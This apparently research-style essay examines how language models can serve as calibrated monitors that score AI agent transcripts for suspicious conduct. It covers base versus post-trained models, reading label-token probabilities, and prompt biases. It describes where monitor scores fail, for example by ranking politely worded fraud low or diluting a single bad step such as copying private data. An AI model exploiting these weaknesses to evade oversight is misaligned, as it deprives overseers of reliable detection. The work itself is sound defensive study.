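Even a base model that predicted such documents perfectly would be predicting what their writers put down. Suppose a transcript, judged on everything it contains, has a probability $b$ of being bad. The writer implied by the prompt says " Yes" to a share $h$ of bad transcripts and a share $f$ of benign ones. The probability that " Yes" comes next is then

$$P(\text{Yes})=hb+f(1-b)=f+(h-f)\,b$$

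This equals $b$ for every transcript only if $h=1$ and $f=0$, meaning the writer is never wrong. If the writer catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly accuses 20% of benign ones, a model that is perfectly calibrated at predicting the writer's text would give a score of 0.27 to a transcript with a 10% chance of being bad, and 0.2 to one that is certainly benign. Those scores are badly calibrated as probabilities that a transcript is bad.

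The ranking in this example stays correct because the score still rises linearly with $b$. That requires the writer to make mistakes at the same rates on every kind of transcript, which people don't do. Suppose people overlook politely worded fraud, so that $h$ is 0.3 and $f$ is 0.05 for polite transcripts. A polite transcript with an 80% chance of being fraudulent then scores 0.25. Suppose people also overreact to swearing, with an $h$ of 0.95 and an $f$ of 0.4. A transcript full of swearing with a 5% chance of being bad then scores 0.43. The transcript that is probably harmless now ranks above the one that is probably fraudulent, and rescaling the scores can't correct the order.

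Likely text and true text can differ on factual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory does not guarantee calibration on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because its questions are unlike the training distribution. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the answer options were listed with letters. One possible explanation is that a lettered list looks like an exam, and documents that contain exams usually give the official answer. If so, the prompt implied a more reliable writer, and a monitor's prompt may be able to do the same.

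Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a pretrained model that is calibrated in a suitable sense must generate falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors. These falsehoods concern arbitrary facts that the model could not work out from its training data. If no single fact is too probable, the rate is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

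Their result concerns a model that generates text, but a monitor's operator can read the probability without sampling a verdict. If a transcript leaves a 70% chance of misconduct, 0.7 is the right score and involves no false statement. If the operator instead samples a verdict from the model's probabilities, it will be wrong 42% of the time, with 21% from " No" when there was misconduct and 21% from " Yes" when there was none.

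### How a reward changes the odds

The 42% error rate is a defect in an assistant, which has to give an answer. Always giving the likelier answer would reduce the rate to 30%. Most users would want that, or an answer such as "probably yes". An assistant that can say only " Yes" or " No" should therefore put nearly all its probability on the likelier one, so its probability of saying " Yes" no longer matches the probability that " Yes" is correct.

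The well-known plot of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training shows the probabilities of answer letters, so it is not evidence that the post-trained model would have claimed to be 99% sure if asked. A model that always picks the likelier answer looks overconfident on such a plot even if it could describe its uncertainty accurately in words.

A simple model of preference training makes the size of the effect explicit. Developers usually don't maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions and multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Let $p$ be the starting probability of " Yes", $q$ the new one, and $r_Y$ and $r_N$ the expected rewards for the two labels. Training then tries to maximise

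$$J(q)=q\,r_Y+(1-q)\,r_N-\beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{(r_Y-r_N)/\beta}$$

So preference training multiplies the base model's odds by an exponential of the reward gap. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same operation, called exponential tilting, to describe the adjustments in their theorem.

Suppose $p$ is 0.7, " Yes" is right in 70% of such cases, and a correct label earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The expected rewards are then 0.7 for " Yes" and 0.3 for " No", a gap of 0.4. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of " Yes" rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, from 2.3 to 127, which raises its probability to about 0.992. " Yes" is still the more likely label, and it is still right 70% of the time.

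The ranking also stays the same. In general the gap is $2p-1$, which grows with $p$, so a higher base probability always leads to a higher new one. For example, a base probability of 0.6 becomes 0.917, which is inflated but still below 0.992.

With more than two options, preference training mainly distorts the probability of the top answer. Base probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would become 0.74, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01 under the same reward and $\beta$. The top score is then 0.34 too high, while the others are each too low by at most 0.15. In GPT-4's plot, the errors after post-training are similarly larger between 60% and 90% than between 10% and 40%.

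The ranking is safe only if the reward gap depends solely on the probability of being right. Suppose raters dislike accusations against courteous agents, so that " Yes" earns 0.3 less when the agent is polite. A polite transcript with a base probability of 0.7 then has a reward gap of only 0.1 and a score of 0.864. A rude transcript with a base probability of 0.6 still scores 0.917, so it now ranks higher. The formula only shows what would cause this change, and whether real post-training affects suspicion scores this way must be tested empirically.

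Developers could also avoid the distortion by scoring the model's probabilities with log loss on questions with known answers. The reward would then be highest, on average, when those probabilities match the true frequencies. Ordinary preference data compare whole responses, and training on them doesn't reward a model for assigning 70% to answers that are right 70% of the time.

### What researchers have measured

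In practice, rewards come from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices and can learn preferences that have little to do with accuracy. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for one such preference. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is better, and added a random confidence rating to the end of each response. When the two responses were identical except for their ratings, the reward models consistently gave higher scores to the one rated 7 to 10 than to the one rated 0 to 3, whether the response was good or bad. When the better response had the low rating, the models also scored the worse response higher much more often than they had without ratings.

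Leng and colleagues then changed the reward, which gives stronger evidence of a cause. They fine-tuned reward models to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, and used them to train Llama 3 8B. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the model's ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

This work measures stated confidence, not label-token probabilities, and it compares RLHF models with supervised fine-tuned versions, not base models. A preference for confident language might also make the probability of " Yes" more extreme, but these experiments don't test that.

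*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor calibration of token probabilities to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that reflected their preferences would give the first response 70% of the two responses' combined probability. Models trained with RLHF or DPO tend to give it more. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

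The formula above predicts the same pattern when $\beta$ is small, but the evidence for this cause is indirect. Xiao and colleagues show that the models are overconfident and that further training helps, but they don't isolate the collapse from other effects of post-training. They also chose four notably miscalibrated models, and left out Meta's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests.

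Their remedy fits the log-loss argument well. They fine-tuned the four models with log loss on the right answers to 3,000 exam questions. ECE on new questions from the same sources fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, and accuracy rose slightly in every model.

The chat format adds to the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the probability of the "true" label was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when an answer appeared as the assistant's reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference ranged from 7 points for Qwen3 30B to 31 points for Gemma 3 4B, and was statistically significant in all six models.

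For a post-trained monitor, the obvious precaution is to put the transcript in the user's message. The model might judge the conduct too leniently if the transcript appeared in the assistant's turn, although the experiment tested only exam answers. A base model has no assistant's turn, and Kadavath and colleagues note that language models usually have no explicit way to tell their own text from text supplied by others. They also found that models tend to overestimate the plausibility of their own samples, so removing the chat roles may not remove every bias towards familiar text.

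### Repairing the scores

Adjusting the temperature can undo a simple stretching of the log-odds. A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model. This fits their earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. But they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

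Later results are mixed. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures on their 3,000 labelled questions, then tested them on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions.

| Model | Same sources: before | Same sources: after | ARC-Challenge: before | ARC-Challenge: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
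| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

The temperature lowered the ECE in every case but left a good deal of error, especially for OLMo 2 and Mistral on the new test. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on MMLU, where a labelled temperature reduced the ECE from 0.108 to 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.167 to 0.023 for Qwen2.5 14B. In *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also on MMLU, a labelled temperature reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B only from 0.257 to 0.226. The fitting procedure and the way of reading confidence may matter as much as the model.

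The reward formula suggests that a single temperature cannot undo the effect of training across the whole probability scale. In the example with a reward of 1 for a correct label and a $\beta$ of 0.1, training adds $10(2p-1)$ to the log-odds. For probabilities near 0.5, this multiplies the log-odds by about six. Near 0 or 1, the added amount levels off at 10 in magnitude, so the log-odds grow by a much smaller factor. The last column below uses a temperature of 5.72, which restores a base probability of 0.7 exactly.

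| Base probability | After reward training | After temperature repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.917 | 0.604 |
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| 0.9 | 0.99996 | 0.856 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999994 | 0.925 |
| 0.999 | 0.99999995 | 0.950 |

The repair works well in the middle of the scale and poorly at the top. By symmetry, it would also work poorly at the bottom, where a transcript with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad would get a score of 5%. A low ECE on exam questions could hide this error, because few exam scores would be that extreme, while nearly all of a monitor's scores would be. The order of the scores is still correct, so a more flexible increasing function could repair them if there were enough labelled cases near the ends of the scale to fit it.

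Temperature scaling also fails when the reward favours one label. Suppose a false alarm scores −1, a correct label scores 1, and a missed case scores 0. The reward gap becomes $3p-2$, and a base probability of 0.6 falls to 0.17. Temperature scaling can't move a probability back across 0.5, so the correction also needs a shift. If the reward depends on the agent's politeness or another feature of the transcript, even a shift won't be enough, because the ranking has changed.

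Several methods avoid labels by using the base model as the reference. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DACA, which chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. DACA uses only questions on which both models prefer the same answer, because on the others the base model's confidence refers to a different answer and the fitted temperature becomes far too high. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, DACA lowered the ECE from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly below the 0.098 from a temperature fitted with labels. Its 2026 successor, Dual-Align, also compares the models' internal layers and came close to the label-fitted temperature on Qwen2.5 14B. BaseCal (Tan and colleagues) feeds the post-trained model's answer to the base model and uses the average probability the base model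 gives its tokens as the confidence. All these methods inherit the base model's errors, so suspicion scores based on them would reproduce the implied writer's mistakes.

### What a base model keeps after rescaling

If post-training has only stretched the scores, a rescaled post-trained model flags the same transcripts as its base model. An operator needs labelled transcripts to check that a base model is calibrated on suspicion, and could use the same transcripts to fit a temperature and a shift to the post-trained model. This weakens the base model's most obvious remaining benefit, which is that it might not need labelled data to be calibrated. The benefit would be greater if a base model stayed calibrated when the kind of traffic changed. Xiao and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge show that a temperature fitted on one set of questions may transfer poorly, but they did not test whether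 the base models would have done better there.

Ranking right answers above wrong ones more reliably would be a more lasting advantage, because rescaling cannot improve a ranking. Tan and colleagues' results offer slight evidence that base models have this advantage. They scored the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B's answers on MMLU in two ways. BaseCal had an ECE of 0.038 and a Brier score of 0.147, while DACA had 0.047 and 0.180. The two are about equally well calibrated, so most of the difference in Brier score probably arises because the base model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better. Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B showed smaller differences in the same direction.

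The comparison with BaseCal may be unreliable. Tan and colleagues' labelled temperature had a worse Brier score than DACA in all three models, although both methods rescale the same model's outputs, so the answers may have been read differently for each method. On TriviaQA, where answers are short free text, the base model's scores and the labelled temperature had almost the same Brier score for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.172 and 0.170. None of these tests involved judging conduct, so they do not show whether a base model ranks suspicious transcripts better than its rescaled post-trained version.

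## Reading a suspicion score from label tokens

To get a suspicion score from a base model, an operator writes a prompt, runs the model on it once and calculates the score from the probabilities of two label tokens. Small details of this procedure can undo the model's calibration. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that how a single space is handled could make a base model's ECE four times as large. The scores still look normal when this happens.

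### Ending the prompt at the verdict

The prompt for a base model should be a document that stops just before a verdict, such as a review log:

```
Transcript review log

Entry 1
Transcript: [a benign example]
Did the agent do anything suspicious? No

Entry 2
Transcript: [a suspicious example]
Did the agent do anything suspicious? Yes

Entry 3
Transcript: [the transcript to score]
Did the agent do anything suspicious?
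```

The finished entries show the model what a verdict looks like and where it goes. Without them, a base model might continue with a paragraph of commentary or another question. The wording and the choice of examples also affect the score, so they have to stay fixed once the operator has set a threshold.

The software then runs the network once over the whole prompt (a forward pass) and reads the log-probabilities of " Yes" and " No" at the last position, without generating any text.

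### From log-probabilities to a score

The log-odds $d$ and the normalised score $s$ are

$$d=\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No}),\qquad s=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose the log-probability of " Yes" is −3.2 and that of " No" is −0.9. The log-odds $d$ are −2.3. The probabilities are 0.041 and 0.407, so the normalised score $s$ is 0.041/0.448, or 0.09. Because $s$ rises with $d$, both rank transcripts in the same order. The raw probability of " Yes" may rank them differently, since it also falls when the model gives more probability to tokens that aren't a verdict.

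LinkedIn uses the same formula to decide whether a member's profile supports a qualification, such as a nursing licence. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes the system, which runs an instruction-tuned model that LinkedIn fine-tuned further. The system accepts a qualification if the normalised score for "YES" reaches a threshold, which engineers can change without retraining the model. The paper warns that normalising over two tokens does not calibrate the scores.

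LinkedIn's earlier system put 20 qualifications in each prompt and had the model write a list of answers. Reordering the qualifications changed 24.8% of the answers with the least training data and 0.86% with the most. When each qualification had its own question and score, reordering changed at most 0.01%. A monitor that checks for several kinds of misconduct should therefore ask about each one separately. The monitor can still process the transcript just once. LinkedIn processes each profile once, attaches up to 200 questions to it, and blocks the model's attention between questions so that they can't influence one another.

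Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, found a more extreme effect of position in masked-diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one. When a prompt had one blank per label, the first blank came out as "yes" for 99.4% of the texts in one dataset and all of them in another. Giving each label its own prompt solved the problem. When the log-odds were read this way, with thresholds fitted on 200 labelled texts, the instruction-tuned models had a higher macro-F1 (F1 averaged over labels) than their base versions in nine of ten comparisons. These are not next-token models, but the result suggests that a base model may not be the better classifier.

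### Probability on other tokens

In the example above, the two labels hold only 45% of the probability. The other 55% could be on different spellings of the same verdicts, such as " no" or " YES", on the opening of a longer answer, such as " Possibly" or " The", or on a line break that skips the verdict. Normalising discards this 55%, which amounts to assuming that it would divide between the verdicts in the same ratio as the labels.

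*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that an answer whose probability is divided among several wordings can lose to a less likely answer with fewer synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) showed that the missing probability cannot change which answer wins if it is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the example, the gap is 0.37 and the missing probability is 0.55, so it could change the winner.

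A monitor needs a version of this test for its own threshold. If every other token stood for one verdict or the other, the true score would lie somewhere in the range

$$P(\text{Yes})\;\le\; s\;\le\; 1-P(\text{No})$$

The range for the example is 0.04 to 0.59, so with a threshold of 0.9 the transcript stays unflagged whatever the other tokens mean. Probabilities of 0.009 for " Yes" and 0.001 for " No" also give a normalised score of 0.9, but the range is 0.009 to 0.999, so the score means very little.

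The simplest remedy is to add up the probabilities of each label's spellings before normalising. Suppose that " yes" has a probability of 0.06 and " no" has 0.12. Including them brings the totals to 0.101 for yes and 0.527 for no, which raises the score from 0.09 to 0.16 and reduces the missing share to 37%. A listed label can still be ambiguous, since " No" might be the start of "No doubt about it". Sampling a few dozen continuations shows what the model tends to write after each label.

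Adding examples to the prompt also helps. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested three base models, GPT-3 curie, GPT-3 davinci and OPT 30B, along with three post-trained ones. A single solved example that listed the answer options greatly increased the probability on those options in every model. With lettered options, that probability came close to 100%.

However, a higher share of probability on the labels doesn't mean more accurate verdicts. On MMLU, curie and OPT 30B were less accurate in settings where they put more probability on the options, with a rank correlation of −0.84 for both. Davinci's accuracy hardly changed. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise against listing the options for base models, and recommend adjusting each answer's probability for how probable the answer is without the question. That advice may not apply to a monitor, because their models date from 2022 or earlier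 and each question had its own options, while a monitor's labels are always the same. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that large base models were well calibrated with lettered options.

An operator can also reject readings in which the label tokens receive less than a minimum share of the probability. A rejected transcript should go to a second prompt or a human reviewer. Scoring it zero would let through any transcript that disrupts the format, and some of those may be unusual for reasons that matter.

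### Spaces and split labels

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Yes" and "Yes" are different tokens with different probabilities. If the prompt ends with "suspicious?", the natural next token is " Yes". If the prompt ends with a space after the question mark, the model has to continue with "Yes" after a separate space token, a sequence that is rare in ordinary text.

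*Mind the Gap* compared the two arrangements on MMLU with lettered answers and 15 models. Keeping the space with the letter lowered the ECE of the base Gemma 3 4B from 0.074 to 0.017, and that of the base Llama 3.1 8B from 0.026 to 0.005. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B stayed at about 0.20 either way, since its overconfidence was much larger than any effect of the space. A comparison of base and post-trained models that separates the space from the letter can therefore understate the base model's calibration advantage. Accuracy also changed, by as much as 11% for one model on HellaSwag.

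Digits need the opposite treatment with some tokenizers. Llama 3.1's tokenizer always separates a digit from the space before it, so a prompt for a numerical rating has to end with the space. Otherwise the next token is the space, and the probabilities of the digits at that position are meaningless.

Longer labels can split into several tokens. If a tokenizer breaks " Suspicious" into " Sus" and "picious", the probability of " Sus" also includes words such as "Suspended". The correct value is the product of the probabilities of the pieces, each given the ones before it:

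$$P(y_1y_2\ldots y_k\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(y_i\mid x,y_1\ldots y_{i-1})$$

Choosing single-token labels is easier, and the software can check them when it loads the model, as Kumar did. Software also often tokenizes the fixed and changing parts of a prompt separately and then joins them, which can produce different tokens at the join than tokenizing the complete prompt would. LinkedIn's procedure checks that the two versions match exactly.

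### Saturated scores and limited precision

Normalised scores cluster near 0 and 1. Log-odds of 7 and 12 become 0.9991 and 0.999994, which look almost the same although the odds differ by a factor of about 150. A monitor that flags only the most suspicious transcripts has to distinguish such scores, so it should store the log-odds and rank transcripts by them.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, give some evidence that log-probabilities remain informative when probabilities have saturated. They had three post-trained models rate answers to questions about images from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on one rating in 83% of cases, yet its ratings correlated best with human ratings, at 0.46. A small network also predicted the human rating within narrower intervals from Gemini's five log-probabilities than from those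 of the other two models. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the relative sizes of the log-probabilities, but Gemini may simply have been the best judge of the three.

Rounding can erase the differences between high scores. Many systems run models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that has no values between 0.996 and 1. Any score above 0.998, which corresponds to log-odds of about 6.2, rounds to exactly 1. Scores near 0 lose much less precision because the format has many more values there, so rounding mainly affects the high-scoring transcripts, which a monitor most needs to rank.

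*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes the same problem in search engines and recommends converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before turning them into probabilities. The conversion prevents new ties but cannot recover detail the logits have already lost. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, so the log-odds move in steps of at least 0.125. Computing the final layer in 32 bits makes the steps finer.

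### Interfaces that hide log-probabilities

An operator who runs an open-weight model can read every logit, but commercial interfaces show less. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) could get at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If a label is missing from such a list, its probability is at most that of the last token shown. Suppose " Yes" has a log-probability of −0.01, " No" is absent and the last token shown has −11. The log-odds are then at least 10.99 but could be much higher. Many highly suspicious transcripts could have only a lower bound, which leaves their order unknown. A missing " Yes" does less harm, because the transcript is usually far below the threshold. Software that assigns a missing label zero probability would give the transcript infinite log-odds and hide the problem.

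Some interfaces don't provide log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documentation warns that support for parameters varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error that OpenAI's interface returns for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Kwok and colleagues get around such limits by having the closed model write out its reasoning and an open model read it and supply the score, so the probabilities come from the open model.

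### Rating scales

A monitor can ask for a suspicion rating from 1 to $G$ instead of a yes or no. Taking the likeliest digit would throw away most of the information, so the usual score is the expected value over the rating tokens:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{G}k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{G}P(k)}$$

If the digits 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10, the numerator is 3.05 and the denominator is 0.90, giving a rating of 3.39. Leaving out the denominator would lower the rating to 3.05 just because 10% of the probability is on other tokens.

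Kwok and colleagues use an expected rating to choose between coding agents' attempts at the same task. Their scale has 20 levels labelled with letters. Letters avoid an ambiguity that arises when a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, since a "1" could be the rating 1 or the start of 15. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a post-trained model, the successful attempt scored higher in 77.5% of pairs with 20 levels, up from 73.1% at the coarsest setting.

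They also compared expected ratings with P(True) on robot videos, using another post-trained model, Qwen 3.6. P(True) tended to reach 1.0 almost at once and then stopped tracking progress. Its rank correlation with the order of the steps was 0.565, compared with 0.966 for the expected rating. The comparison somewhat favours the expected rating, which was averaged over five runs. Kwok and colleagues do not report whether the log-odds of "true" would have avoided the saturation.

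An expected rating is not a probability, even when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rating of 3.39 becomes 0.60, but nothing in the procedure ensures that 60% of transcripts with that score are bad. The expected rating also hides how the probability is spread across ratings, because an even split between 1 and 5 gives the same result as certainty about 3. A yes-or-no question is a more direct way to get a calibrated score.

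### Scoring a long transcript

The record of an agent's work can run to hundreds of steps. The monitor can read the whole record and give one score, or score each step and combine the results.

Scoring the whole record at once lets the model connect events that are far apart. In the university admissions case from *PreAct-Bench*, a monitor that saw the steps separately would have little reason to flag any of them. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) also scores a coding agent's finished run as a whole, using a trained reward model and a weighted list of criteria. It does so partly because its training labels apply to whole runs, as a monitor's labels often do.

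Splitting the judgement into criteria may help, up to a point. Kwok and colleagues got between 75.2% and 76.4% of pairs right with any one of three criteria, and 78.3% by averaging all three. But in *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) asked post-trained models to check whether an agent's stored memories were supported by its history, and found that asking them to verify extra details, all of them true, could make them reject more valid memories. A monitor with a long checklist might similarly flag more benign transcripts.

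Reading only the agent's final message can miss earlier failures. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that controlling the risk visible in a final answer does not control the risk of the whole run, unless that answer reflects earlier failures. For example, an agent could copy private data at step 12 and still finish with a correct report.

Step-by-step scoring requires a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a transcript has 200 steps, of which 199 have log-odds of −5 and one has +4. The maximum is +4, the mean of the three highest steps is −2, and the mean of all steps is −4.96, almost the same as for a transcript with no bad step.

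The maximum catches a single bad step, but it produces more false alarms on longer transcripts. If each benign step has an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a monitor will flag 2% of benign transcripts with 20 steps and 18% of those with 200. The threshold therefore has to be set using whole transcripts of realistic length.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared such rules on 13 datasets. It measured how unusual the model's internal activations were at each step, so the results may not carry over to label tokens. The maximum was best or tied for best on only three datasets. It worked well on agent tasks, where a single step in which the agent gave up stood out. Averaging a few high-scoring steps worked better on arithmetic, where an error disturbed several steps slightly. By the same logic, the maximum should suit detecting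 a single theft, and an average of several steps should suit detecting a slow build-up. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) also tests the first and last turns alone, using the agent's confidence in its own actions.

A compromise is to score each step with everything before it in the prompt. The model can then connect a step to earlier ones, and the operator gets a warning before the run ends. If the software saves its computations on the earlier text, the model only has to process the new step and the question for each new score.

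Combining the step scores into one score for the transcript loses calibration, whichever method is used. Suppose a transcript has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of being bad, and the base model correctly scores each one at 0.1. The maximum and the mean are both 0.1, but the chance that at least one step is bad is 65%. Real steps are not independent, so no fixed formula gives the right probability. The operator has to fit the combined score to labelled transcripts, which removes the hoped-for advantage of using a base model, that it would need no labels.

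## How wording, examples and label choice move the score

A base model can give the same transcript different scores when the rest of the prompt changes. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed GPT-3 two labelled film reviews and had it label others as positive or negative. The 2.7-billion-parameter version got 88.5% right when the negative example came first, but only 51.3%, barely better than guessing, when the positive one did. The GPT-3 and GPT-2 models in the study had not been fine-tuned, so the results apply directly to base models.

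### The labels in the examples

Scores shift partly because models favour the labels that appear most often in the prompt and those that appear last. When three positive reviews came before one negative review in the prompt, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. Accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on the order of one set of four examples. It often still varied widely with 16 examples and with larger models.

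The last worked example in the previous section's short review log ends in " Yes", so the log will probably produce higher scores than it would with its two examples swapped. Averaging the log-odds from both orders should cancel part of the effect, but this requires running the model twice.

Favouring the more frequent label can be reasonable. If nine of the last ten entries in a real log were flagged, a sensible reader would expect the next one to be flagged too. The preference hurt accuracy here because the test set was balanced. A monitor's prompt with one example of each label implies that about half of all transcripts are bad. If the true share is one in a thousand, a prompt of reasonable length can't hold enough examples to reflect it, so the operator has to correct for the base rate afterwards.

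### Common words and competing words

Models also predict a word more often if it is common in their training text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the correlation between a label's frequency on the web and how often the model predicted it was 0.67.

" Yes" and " No" are both very common, but a model can assign one a higher probability even without a question. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, by checking which answer GPT-3 gave a higher probability when the passage and question were left out. For the versions with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, it was the answer that is more common in BoolQ, while for those with 6.7 and 175 billion it was the other one. A correction for one model therefore may not suit another, even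 within the same family.

A related problem is surface form competition, in which synonyms split probability among themselves. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 assigns "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A."

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a short, uninformative prompt from the same domain:

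$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For the sentence "The bar closed because", the uninformative prompt is "because". An answer scores well if it is more likely after the full sentence than after "because" alone. This method was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model.

They also removed the competition between wordings by reversing the order of the sentences. When the model scored explanations for the bar closing, "it was 3:30AM" had a log-probability of about −20, compared with −16 for "it was 3 AM", which makes it roughly 55 times less likely. When the explanation came first and the model scored the words "the bar closed", the log-probability was about −12 for both. The earlier difference therefore came from how the explanations were worded, since both made the closing about equally likely.

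The correction did little on BoolQ. The best result was 64.0%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.2%. Holtzman and colleagues think the questions required more reasoning than these models could manage, and correcting a preference for one label doesn't improve their reasoning.

A monitor uses the same two labels every time, so a fixed preference between them is easy to correct. Correction is harder if the way the model splits probability among synonyms depends on the transcript. Suppose the model gives transcript A a probability of 0.60 for " Yes" and 0.40 for " No". For transcript B it gives 0.35 to " Yes", 0.35 to " Definitely" and 0.30 to " No". B is more suspicious, with 0.70 on affirmative answers, but its normalised score from " Yes" and " No" is only 0.54, below A's 0.60. Adding up the synonyms' probabilities corrects the ranking, which dividing each label's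 probability by a constant cannot do. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) expanded each label into five synonyms for this reason, and reports a large gain on a two-label sentiment test when it combined them with a correction for label preference.

Label length can also affect the score, because a label with more tokens tends to get a lower probability. "Clean" and "toxic" are natural labels for moderation, but *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) lists them among the pairs that some tokenizers split into different numbers of tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a correction that covers the whole label, whereas earlier methods relied on single-token labels. A monitor with single-token labels doesn't need this correction.

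### Answer format and the number of examples

Kadavath and colleagues compared two formats that both list the possible answers. In one, the model answers with the letter of an option. In the other, which is the default in BIG Bench, it writes out the option. The base models were less well calibrated when they wrote out the answer. Short, fixed labels therefore seem to improve calibration even when the options are already listed.

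Because the base models tend not to choose "none of the above", harmless transcripts may look suspicious to a monitor that lists several kinds of misconduct. For example, if the monitor's prompt offers "(A) theft", "(B) sabotage" and "(C) none of the above", the only benign answer is (C). This is another reason to ask a separate question about each kind of misconduct.

In their tests of P(True), Kadavath and colleagues used a baseline they call zero-shot, a fixed prompt with six hand-written examples, three true and three false. They compared it with a prompt containing twenty examples from the task itself. Randomly chosen examples show the model roughly how often answers in that task are true. This would move all the scores towards the right average without changing their order much, which may explain why the extra examples improved calibration more than AUROC. If so, a monitor would benefit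 in the same way only if its examples resembled its real traffic in both content and share of bad cases.

Twenty examples gave the best Brier scores on all the tasks. But on programming problems and school mathematics, the answers the model rated above 0.5 were more often right with the six hand-written examples. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that this may be because the answers in these tasks are long. Agent transcripts are longer still, so an operator should test whether extra examples help before adding them to the prompt.

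### The document that the prompt implies

A prompt also suggests what kind of document the model is reading and who wrote it. An entry in an incident archive was probably filed because an incident occurred, unlike an entry in a routine audit log. A base model that has learned this pattern would give the same transcript a higher score if the prompt presented it as an entry in an incident archive rather than an audit log.

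The closest experimental evidence again comes from film reviews. Zhao and colleagues wrote 15 versions of their sentiment prompt, including questions and answers, conversations and imitation web pages. Some formats were more accurate than others on average, but accuracy in every format depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained. The versions also used different label words, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label words from the effect of the kind of document the prompt implied.

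If a heading multiplies the odds of " Yes" by the same factor for every transcript, the ranking stays the same. But a heading that implies a different reviewer could change the ranking. A security auditor would object to an agent that shares a password, while a customer-service manager might object more to one that is rude. The description of the reviewer and the policy is therefore part of the scoring rule, and operators should write it as carefully as instructions for a human reviewer.

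### Contextual calibration

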